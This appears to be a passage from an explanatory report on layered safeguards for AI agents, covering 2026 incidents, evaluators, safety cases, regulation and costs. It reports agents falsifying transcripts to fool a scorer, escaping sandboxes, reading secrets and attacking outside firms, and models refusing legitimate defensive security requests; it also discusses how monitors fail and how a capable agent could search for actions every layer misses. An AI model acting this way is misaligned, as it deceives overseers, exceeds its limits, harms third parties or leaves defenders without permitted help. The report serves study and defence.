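The agents' own records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, and it could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden changes. The agents seem to have been practising ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, so the two organisations may be describing different records. There was also too much material for METR's three people to read in six days, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable.

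METR has proposed that incident investigations establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive anyone and whether the planned remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour in detail but not the safeguards or the remedies, so most of the evidence on how OpenAI's safeguards performed still comes from OpenAI.

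## What can organisations and society add?

Each technical safeguard needs an owner who keeps it working, notices when it fails and follows up on its reports. The owner also needs the authority to stop the agent, or quick access to somebody who has it. The online shop's developer might set up an excellent sandbox and then change jobs. If nobody takes over the list of approved addresses, it will probably grow with every request until it restricts very little.

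Responsibilities are most easily left unassigned when two organisations share the work. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that their test agents had no internet access. If a named person had been responsible for testing the connection before every run, they would probably have found it open. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that two of its outside testing partners had also found incidents in which OpenAI's models went beyond the intended limits of a test.

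### A deadline for stopping an agent

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI changed how its staff respond to alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new procedure. Classifiers examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

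In June, on-call staff advised against stopping a run even though the alert about it was genuine. The new procedure makes stopping the default, so doubt is enough reason to pause. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to staff instead of software.

The deadline could make a large difference. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop them. At that average rate, they would have read about 86 if responders had stopped them after 30 minutes.

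However, OpenAI had already announced this deadline when an agent left its sandbox on Sunday 20 September. If California's account is accurate, that run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the problem. The weekend may have slowed the response. An automatic stop would not depend on who was on duty, although it would also interrupt some harmless runs.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI also paused much of its training. In August, it suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. After the 20 September incident, it suspended training of its most capable models until 1 October. It shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for that month because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic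 announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A pause prevents harm only while it lasts, unless the company uses the time to fix something. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI used its 11-day pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown faults in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. Some of these let the agents reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the faults, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

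These results suggest that the pause was necessary, since the environments still had ways out after the security work in August. They are weaker evidence that the pause was long enough. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity", so a more difficult route may still exist. OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough, although it had a strong interest in resuming.

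### What is a safety case?

On 28 September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways.

Suppose the shop's owner claims that the coding assistant will not cause a serious leak of customer data while it fixes the checkout page. The safety case might rest on three supporting claims, with invented evidence:

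| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot read the customer database | A search of the sandbox found no database key, and the database refused a test connection | Somebody later puts a key in the project folder |
| If it obtained customer data anyway, it could not send the data out | The egress control blocked all 300 test uploads | An approved website also accepts uploads |
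| If data did get out, staff would stop the assistant within 30 minutes | On-call staff met this limit in ten drills | All ten drills took place during working hours |

The argument is that a leak requires the first two claims to both be false, and that a quick response would keep the leak small. This assumes that the layers do not share a cause of failure. A reviewer could challenge that assumption by asking whether the same administrator's password controls both the database and the egress control.

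The format helps because a reviewer can challenge a particular step. By the 3/n rule, for example, 300 blocked uploads show only that fewer than 1 in 100 similar uploads would get through. The last column lists what the shop's owner should keep checking, and each row can have a named person responsible for it.

A safety case is only as reliable as its evidence, and the company that writes it usually wants to go ahead. It also goes out of date whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change. For training, the company has to write the case before the run starts, because agents can cause harm during training. A case written for the model's release would have come after the incident of 20 September.

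Apollo Research has agreed to examine four claims about OpenAI's models that would fit naturally into a safety case. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces them:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use.
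4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

If OpenAI could not detect such reasoning, finding no attempts in its records would be weak evidence that there had been none. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which weakens the case for both the third and fourth claims.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can check a safety case without sharing the company's interest in the result. Evaluators used to test mainly finished models, but in September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let them work inside the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

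The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used computers that never left the building. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had missed or not yet fixed. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

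The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers could not tell whether an omission protected a trade secret or hid a problem. METR and Redwood expect later evaluations to be more open.

The two companies have since made several longer arrangements.

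| Evaluator | Company | Task | A limit on the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks and safety practices with employee-level access | Only six researchers |
| Accenture, a consultancy | Anthropic | Observe how Anthropic trains and deploys models | Anthropic pays for the work and has other business with Accenture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Assess the four claims about subversion | Six people for four months |
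| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run, though the two have provisionally agreed on a further study of monitoring |
| Transluce, a research organisation | OpenAI | Check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

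Evaluators need enough time and staff to find what the company has missed. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Employee-level access gives them as many documents as an employee receives, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people can still investigate a few questions well, but nobody should treat their work as an inspection of the whole company.

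OpenAI's agreements of 16 November restrict access more tightly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told WXPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These restrictions weaken the evaluators as an independent layer, because evaluators whose sources are chosen by the company may miss the same problems it does.

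OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and it can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than the summer pilot's because readers will at least know where information is missing.

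Access is still well short of what Altman promised. thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap matters because the response failed there in June and, allegedly, in September. Three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat. They had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI said it dismissed them over information shared in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

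Money can also compromise an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing having non-profits use their own funding, which would remove the direct payment but limit how many people they could send.

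### Investigations after an incident

METR also wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents by reading the agents' transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The investigators could then tell whether an incident was an isolated mistake or part of a wider problem. For example, if agents attacked an outside company because of one badly written task, developers could rewrite the task, but if training had rewarded similar behaviour across many tasks, they would have to change the training.

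METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents. At OpenAI, it had asked for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and for the chance to analyse internal incidents, but its November agreement initially covers a single training run. For now, each company decides whether to invite investigators and what they may see, so companies with the most to hide are the least likely to be investigated.

### Ten principles for managing agents

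A company with no outside evaluator, like the shop, still needs to know which measures to adopt. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles in the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write. The companion report assigns each principle to a stage in an agent's life. The last column of the table applies the principles to the shop's assistant.

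| Stage | Principle | What it requires | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | Permissions that cover only the current task and change with it | Access to the checkout code alone |
| | Traceable identity | Credentials that show which agent acted, and for whom | The assistant saves code under its own name, on the developer's behalf |
| | Auditability | Records from which investigators can reconstruct what the agent did | A log that the assistant cannot edit |
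| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Tests and release conditions that suit the agent's autonomy and the sensitivity of its work | A trial on a copy of the shop |
| | Adversarial resilience | The ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks | Tests with instructions planted in web pages |
| | Multi-agent stability | Protection against failures that arise when agents interact | A limit on how many other agents it can start |
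| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Continuous checks that the agent still behaves as it did when the company approved it | An alert when it starts using unfamiliar tools |
| | Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse its work, and it cannot interfere | A stop button outside the sandbox, and a backup |
| | Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted | A short explanation with each change |
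| | Human oversight | People decide at set points, chosen by risk and reversibility | Approval before a change reaches the live site |

The companion report finds the strongest agreement on the design principles. Authorities in Singapore, China and the United States recommend least privilege or something close to it, and leading developers have already built it into their products. Interoperable tools are also more common for principles that come from established security engineering. Agent identity is a newer subject, but OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests cryptographically, so websites can confirm that the requests are genuine.

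Testing and deployment have fewer established practices. Multi-agent stability is among the newest principles, and researchers are still working out how to protect the chain of tools and services an agent depends on. This is worrying because the largest incident of 2026 involved hundreds of agents coordinating on a message board. Testing each agent separately might not have revealed what they would do together.

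Some operating principles are harder to put into practice than others. Regulators widely agree that people must be able to stop an agent, and developers are moving from a single off switch to graded responses, such as slowing the agent's use of tools before shutting it down. Legibility is well established as a legal aim but harder to achieve, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision. Approval fatigue also limits human oversight, even where rules firmly require it.

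No single organisation can apply all ten. An agent's developer has to build the stop mechanism, the shop has to decide when to use it, and a cloud provider may control the machine on which the agent runs. The companion report therefore divides the tasks among these organisations, which helps clarify who is responsible for each one. It does not cover an agent that works as its engineers intended but pursues a harmful goal. It also leaves for future work how to retire an agent safely, including how to revoke its credentials and end any tasks it left running.

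### What is law and what is voluntary?

The main American commitment is a voluntary accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed at the White House in late September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements partly as a way of keeping that promise. A company that broke the accord would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty under it.

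The EU's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

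The Act also has rules for high-risk uses of AI, including requirements for automatic record-keeping and a way for people to stop the system. The EU has postponed these rules until at least December 2027, and they would not normally cover a coding assistant. Even least privilege, perhaps the most widely accepted of the ten principles, is not yet an enforceable rule, according to the companion report.

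Some US states have taken up the subject, including Illinois with SB 315 and New York with the RAISE Act. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. A reporting deadline helps only after someone has noticed the incident. Anthropic took roughly three months to find its earliest case, so a 72-hour limit would have sped up the report but not the discovery. Duties to monitor agents and keep records are therefore as important as the duty to report.

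Lawsuits can add pressure where there are few specific rules, as California's case against OpenAI may do. But a court usually acts after the harm, and its decision may take years.

### Preparing society for failures

Rules for developers also do little about models that developers no longer control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An ability that only a few companies control today may therefore be widely available within a year.

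The 2025 edition of the consensus divided safety research into risk assessment, development and control. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This is the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. It corresponds roughly to the outermost level of a nuclear plant's defences.

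Resisting a harm means stopping it even though somebody has the means to attempt it. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order against the sequences of dangerous organisms and refuse suspicious orders. This works whether the customer learned the sequence from an AI model or a textbook, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a model's refusal training. But attackers can look for a company that does not screen. If nine out of ten suppliers screen, a determined attacker may still evade screening much more than 10% of the time, which is why the Singapore Consensus calls for screening across the global supply chain.

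A society absorbs an attack if essential services keep working throughout. Engineers can harden critical software by removing faults and by separating its parts, so that one fault exposes less of the system. For example, a hospital that runs its patient records separately from its email could still treat patients after an attack on the email system.

Recovery depends on incident response. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Those organisations could then look for damage and replace any exposed credentials. The Singapore Consensus also recommends shared reporting of incidents, and compares this to how competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. Such a system might have prompted Anthropic to search its records sooner.

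Defenders have to adapt their systems before the next attack. Developers can help by giving security teams restricted early access to a powerful model, so that they can find and fix faults before attackers have anything comparable. If open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind, defenders have roughly that long, or less if an attacker steals a model or gets around its safeguards.

Each fault needs a fix that somebody has to write, release and install. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models have abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a serious fault in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at the time,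 so most users could not install the correction for months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that efforts to build resilience are uneven and largely untested. In agent identification, for example, some developers' agents sign their requests, while some popular agents ignore the files in which websites state what automated visitors may do. Resilience is hard to test because severe attacks are rare. Drills can show whether people know what to do, but, as with other tests, a real attacker may do something the organisers did not imagine.

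### Does resilience shift the burden to the public?

Developers earn the revenue from capable models, while hospitals, volunteer programmers and DNA companies have to prepare for when those models fail. For example, the maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's incident had not agreed to take part in the test. If society becomes good at absorbing such failures, developers may also feel less pressure to prevent them.

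The Singapore Consensus gives some support to this objection, stating that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. It was far easier for Anthropic and Irregular to check one internet connection than for every organisation online to prepare for an agent that came through it. Where a developer can prevent a harm this easily, asking the public to adapt instead is unfair and inefficient.

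Developers cannot prevent every harm, because even a careful company cannot control what a rival releases or what a stranger does with a downloaded model. Many resilience measures are also worth having for other reasons. Hardened software resists human criminals too, and DNA screening would be useful even if language models did not exist. Waiting to prepare until every developer behaves well would leave the public exposed.

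This is a good argument for resilience, but it does not settle who should pay. Governments could require developers to fund repairs to widely used software, or make them liable for the damage their agents cause. Liability would give developers a financial reason to prevent incidents even if society had become better at coping with them. The companion report describes insurance and liability as promising, but says methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility are still at an early stage. Responsibility would be particularly hard to attribute in a case like Irregular's, where one company built the model and another ran the test.

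## What do layered safeguards cost, and when do they backfire?

Safeguards use computing power and engineering time, slow agents down, take up people's attention, and prevent agents from doing some of their work. Companies that run agents have published few figures on these effects, and most of the figures come from one product or one test.

### The direct costs

OpenAI describes the computing it uses to monitor GPT-6 Astra as significant, which gives little idea of the price. The cost depends mainly on the kind of layer. A rule layer only compares text, so it costs almost nothing to run, while a model judge has to read part of the conversation each time. Judges also add delay. If a judge takes two seconds per action and the shop's coding assistant needs 200 actions to fix the checkout page, one judge adds nearly seven minutes. Three judges add 20 minutes if they work one after another, or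 about seven if they work at the same time, but they use the same amount of computing either way. Some delays are far longer, such as the 11 days OpenAI went without training its most capable models after the incident of 20 September.

Figures for engineering costs are even harder to find. Somebody has to write the rules, review each new connection and repair the safeguard when the product changes. Anthropic, for example, had to restructure Claude Cowork because the whole product stopped working when a virtual machine failed to start. This work is hard to separate from building the product, which may be why companies rarely put a price on it.

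Researchers have more often measured how much work agents lose to safeguards, and their results vary widely. CaMeL lost about 1 in 12 of the tasks an undefended agent could do, while another rule-based defence cut the usefulness of command-line agents by 64–75% on most of the models tested. A company therefore can't assume that its own agents will lose as little work to a safeguard as agents did in somebody else's test.

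The available figures on human attention are in requests, not minutes. If each request takes 15 seconds, a developer who gets 100 a day spends 25 minutes on them. Claude Code's sandbox, which cut requests by 84%, would reduce that to 4 minutes. The actual time saved is probably greater, because an interrupted developer also needs time to get back to work.

### False alarms add up

Independent layers multiply their miss rates, but their false alarms accumulate. Suppose that three independent layers each stop 2% of harmless actions. A harmless action goes ahead only if all three allow it, which happens 0.98³ = 94.1% of the time. Together they stop 5.9%. In general, if the layers stop shares f₁, f₂, … , fₙ of harmless actions, the combined share is

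1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ),

which is close to the simple sum when the shares are small.

A person who asks an agent one question would hardly notice a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. But an agent that takes ten steps has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, and one that takes 200 steps will have about 12 on average. For 90% of 200-step tasks to finish without a false alarm, the three layers together could stop only about 1 harmless action in 1,900, or about 1 in 5,700 for each layer. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, and even at that rate a 200-step task has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. These calculations treat each step as independent. Real tasks often repeat similar steps, so false alarms will tend to cluster, with many in some tasks and none in others.

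Some false alarms do little harm because the agent finds another way to do the task, but others need a person's attention. Auto mode calls the user after 20 refusals in a session, and three layers with a combined false-alarm rate of 5.9% would produce that many after about 340 harmless actions. Users interrupted this often by false alarms will probably start approving requests without reading them.

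Each additional layer also catches fewer harmful actions than the one before. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 1,000 of them harmful, and each layer independently stops 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones that reach it.

| Layer added | Additional harmful actions stopped | Additional harmless actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
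| First | 900 | 20,000 | 22 |
| Second | 90 | 19,600 | 220 |
| Third | 9 | 19,200 | 2,100 |

If a false alarm costs $1 of somebody's time, the third layer is worth having only if the average harmful action would cost more than about $2,100. A leaked customer database would cost far more than that and a badly named file would cost less, so the company should use the third layer for actions that could leak the database and let the assistant name files without it.

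If the three layers all stop the same harmless actions, together they stop only 2% of all harmless actions, but layers that agree this closely probably also miss the same harmful actions. A company that chooses very different layers to catch more attacks should expect more false alarms.

### Why some organisations pay for containment

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking, government and business software. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else, but they disagreed about how to get one. Some organisations judge a system by its results in use, some rely on staged tests and reviews, and some accept a measured rate of error. Others treat the model as untrusted and rely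 on the architecture around it, which the researchers call "containment-based trust". Many organisations combine several approaches.

The clearest example of containment came from a national government's digital services, which handle personal data on millions of citizens. The organisation's main rule was that the language model must never receive real personal data, so software masked the data first. This let about 94% of the development staff use generative AI every day while the organisation was still writing its policies and working out its other safeguards.

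A telecommunications architect wanted one AI system to write the code and a different one to write the guardrails that check it, just as programmers should not be the only people to test their own work. Another interviewee's organisation has one language model check another's output.

Bosch and colleagues say this approach is expensive because it requires duplicate models, separated data and more complex infrastructure, but they give no figures. Organisations pay for it when a failure would be serious and they have little confidence in the model. Those with less demanding requirements usually use less containment and rely on results or testing. One interviewee develops crew-scheduling software for airlines, which have used such software for decades without being able to see how it reaches its decisions. He thought AI was most useful for recovering from disruptions, where errors show up within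 seconds. Elaborate containment would make little sense when someone can notice and correct a mistake that quickly.

An organisation can also have more safeguards than its use of AI requires, which the researchers call "unnecessary friction". A bank in the study had strong controls and required human approval, although its AI only made suggestions. The bank's interviewee acknowledged that this slowed work down but described it as a deliberate choice to reduce risk.

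The researchers chose the sample for variety, so it can't show how common any of these approaches is. They also did not measure whether organisations that paid more had fewer failures. Yang's results suggest that some of the money may be poorly spent, since a second model judge added only about a third of a layer's protection. Masking personal data is probably better value, because it protects the data even when every model makes the same mistake.

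### How an extra layer can reduce safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States quickly deployed more guards at its nuclear facilities. Experts told Congress that the facilities needed still more, according to Stanford's page for *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). In that paper, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could backfire because a single fault can make all the layers fail, people may take less care when others share their job, and apparent protection can encourage people to take greater risks.

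Sagan built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which explains why some systems have accidents that nobody can entirely prevent. Their parts interact in ways that operators cannot foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part quickly affects others. A small fault can then spread before anyone understands it, as at Three Mile Island. A backup or an alarm adds another part and new connections, so it can make such an accident more likely.

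Institutional Investor retells Sagan's example of an aircraft with two additional engines. The plane is less likely to lose all its engines, but there are now twice as many engines that could explode and bring it down. The same trade-off applies to the shop's safeguards. Let p be the chance that a layer misses an attack, and let e be the chance that a fault in the layer's own software gives the attacker control of the whole system. With n independent layers, the chance that the attack succeeds is roughly

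pⁿ + n × e.

If p is 10% and e is 0.1%, the attack succeeds about 1.2% of the time with two layers and 0.40% with three. It then rises slightly to 0.41% with four layers and 0.50% with five. The best number of layers depends on how reliable the layers are, and a layer with broad powers over the system usually has a higher e.

OpenAI's Artifactory server was a layer of this kind, since the agents escaped through faults in it. The agents' rapid spread through Hugging Face's systems also fits Perrow's description of tight coupling. Layers can interfere with each other even without an attack, as when Cowork's virtual machine blocked companies' security monitoring.

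Sagan's point about people taking less care does not apply to mechanical parts, since a backup pump runs the same whether or not there is another pump. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards, unlike independent components, affect each other's performance. He thought the same problem could arise wherever managers decide how many people should do a safety-critical job. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied people doing routine error-checking. They started from the view that these people's motivation depends on how reliable they think the rest of the system is.

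Adding a second reviewer does harm only if it makes both reviewers considerably less careful. Suppose one reviewer at the shop would catch 90% of harmful changes alone. If a second joins and both relax until they catch only 60% each, together they miss 0.4² = 16%, assuming they make independent mistakes, compared with 10% for one reviewer alone. Under the same assumption, the second reviewer still helps as long as each catches more than about 68%. A rule layer's catch rate does not fall in this way, but the people who maintain the rules might become less careful if they expect a model judge to catch whatever the rules miss.

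Sagan calls it "overcompensation" when people use added protection to justify taking more risk. For example, if the shop's owner installs a sandbox that halves the chance of harm per task, then gives the assistant four times as many tasks, the expected harm doubles. This may still be sensible, since the shop also gets four times as much work done. It becomes a mistake if the owner overestimates the sandbox, as some testers did in the cyber evaluations of 2026, or if most of the extra harm falls on customers.

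It is less clear how often extra layers backfire in practice. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect is possible under its assumptions, but not how common it is at real facilities. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished between failures that spread from one component to another and failures with a shared external cause. The two kinds need different remedies. A barrier between two layers can stop a failure from spreading, but it does not help if the same administrator's password controls both.

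Designers can avoid much of the danger by choosing simple layers that differ from each other. A simple layer has fewer faults of its own and fewer connections to other parts. A rule that blocks all uploads is much easier to check than a judge that considers each one. Some of the best measures add no component. If the developer never gives the assistant the database key, there is no new software to fail and no alarm for a tired employee to ignore. Using different mechanisms also makes it less likely that one fault will disable every layer, although each mechanism needs somebody who understands it. Sagan's argument is therefore much stronger against adding another complicated monitor or approver than against removing access the agent does not need.

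### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

A safeguard can also obstruct people who are trying to limit harm. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion, it had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. Its staff first tried to analyse them with leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. This meant sending the models many real attack commands and the attackers' exploit code. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

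Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, within Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of model attracted more attention than the intrusion. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stressed that Hugging Face had tried American models first.

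Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, points out that OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers for the attacking agents, while other providers' safeguards hindered the defenders. Hugging Face advised other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

One company's experience does not show how often this happens. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests.

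| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Telling a model that the work was authorised did not help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the statement from the requests that had included it, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the models treated the statement itself as suspicious.

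The study used models from 2024, so its percentages may not apply to current ones. It also counted vague answers as refusals. But even a modest refusal rate is a problem for a defensive agent that makes many requests. At 12.2%, an agent that needs ten answers has a 73% chance of at least one refusal, if refusals are independent. With no person there to rephrase the question, the agent may leave the work unfinished.

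*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) explains why better filtering alone cannot block attackers without also blocking defenders. An investigator and an attacker may submit the same code, so a filter that examines only the code cannot tell them apart. The provider may help an attacker by allowing the request, or leave a company without help during an attack by refusing it. Accepting the user's explanation doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can write the same one.

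A provider could instead give known defenders a credential that reduces the restrictions. Siddik argues that an independent party should issue the credential, that it should expire, and that the provider should be able to revoke it and check how it was used. An attacker could still steal one, and a small company might not have one when it needs it. Running the model on the company's own machines avoids both problems, but the provider can't then filter or update it centrally. Each option gives defenders easier access but adds some risk of misuse.

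### Who pays and who benefits

Safeguards often burden people other than those they protect. A developer pays for the computing and may lose customers who want a faster agent. Users wait for approvals and lose some tasks to false alarms. Much of the benefit goes to others, such as the shop's customers or a company that an agent would otherwise have attacked. Hugging Face, by contrast, lost time to safeguards meant to protect other people.

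The decision rule for containment can give a different answer for a developer than for society when the developer bears only part of the damage. Suppose each year a layer costs a developer $2 million and prevents $6 million of expected damage, of which the developer would bear $1.5 million. The layer is worth having for society, but the developer would save $500,000 a year by dropping it.

Competition strengthens the incentive. Suppose there are two such developers, and one can take $3 million of business from the other by dropping the layer and selling a faster agent. An incident at either company causes public distrust and stricter rules for both, so each developer bears $1.5 million of the $6 million of damage and the public bears $3 million. The table gives one developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with both keeping the layer.

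| | The rival keeps the layer | The rival drops the layer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the layer | 0 | −4.5 |
| The developer drops the layer | +3.5 | −1 |

The developer is better off dropping the layer whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop it and each loses $1 million. Both would have preferred that everyone keep the layer, and so would the public, which loses $6 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

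The result depends on the invented numbers. A developer gains up to $5 million by dropping the layer, so neither would drop it if the law made each pay for all $6 million of the damage it caused. A rule requiring both to keep the layer would also work if somebody checked that they did. Customers could solve the problem themselves if enough of them preferred the safer agent, but an agent's miss rate is harder for them to measure than its speed. Published results from independent tests would help them choose.

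Developers do not always follow this logic. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 without a guarantee that competitors would do the same. But they had just had serious incidents, which made it unusually clear what they themselves stood to lose. The incentive to drop a layer is probably strongest after a long period without incidents, when the developer is still paying for the computing and nobody can tell how much harm the layer has prevented.

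## Would layers still hold against far more capable agents?

The calculation behind layered safeguards works best when harmful actions occur roughly at random. A very capable agent pursuing a goal could instead look for an action that every layer misses. An increase in ability might also weaken several layers at once, so safeguards that work well today could fail against later agents.

### Chance and search

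Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates the difference in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program misbehave, only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is dangerous. A billion random inputs a second would not include one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program may still be able to construct one. Yudkowsky adds that the danger comes from the search itself, whether or not the searcher is an enemy.

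The same reasoning applies to layers. If the online shop has four independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past them all. But an agent that could predict how the layers would respond could consider many actions and propose only one that it expected to succeed. If the joint miss rate is q, the chance that at least one of n independent candidates would get through is

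1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

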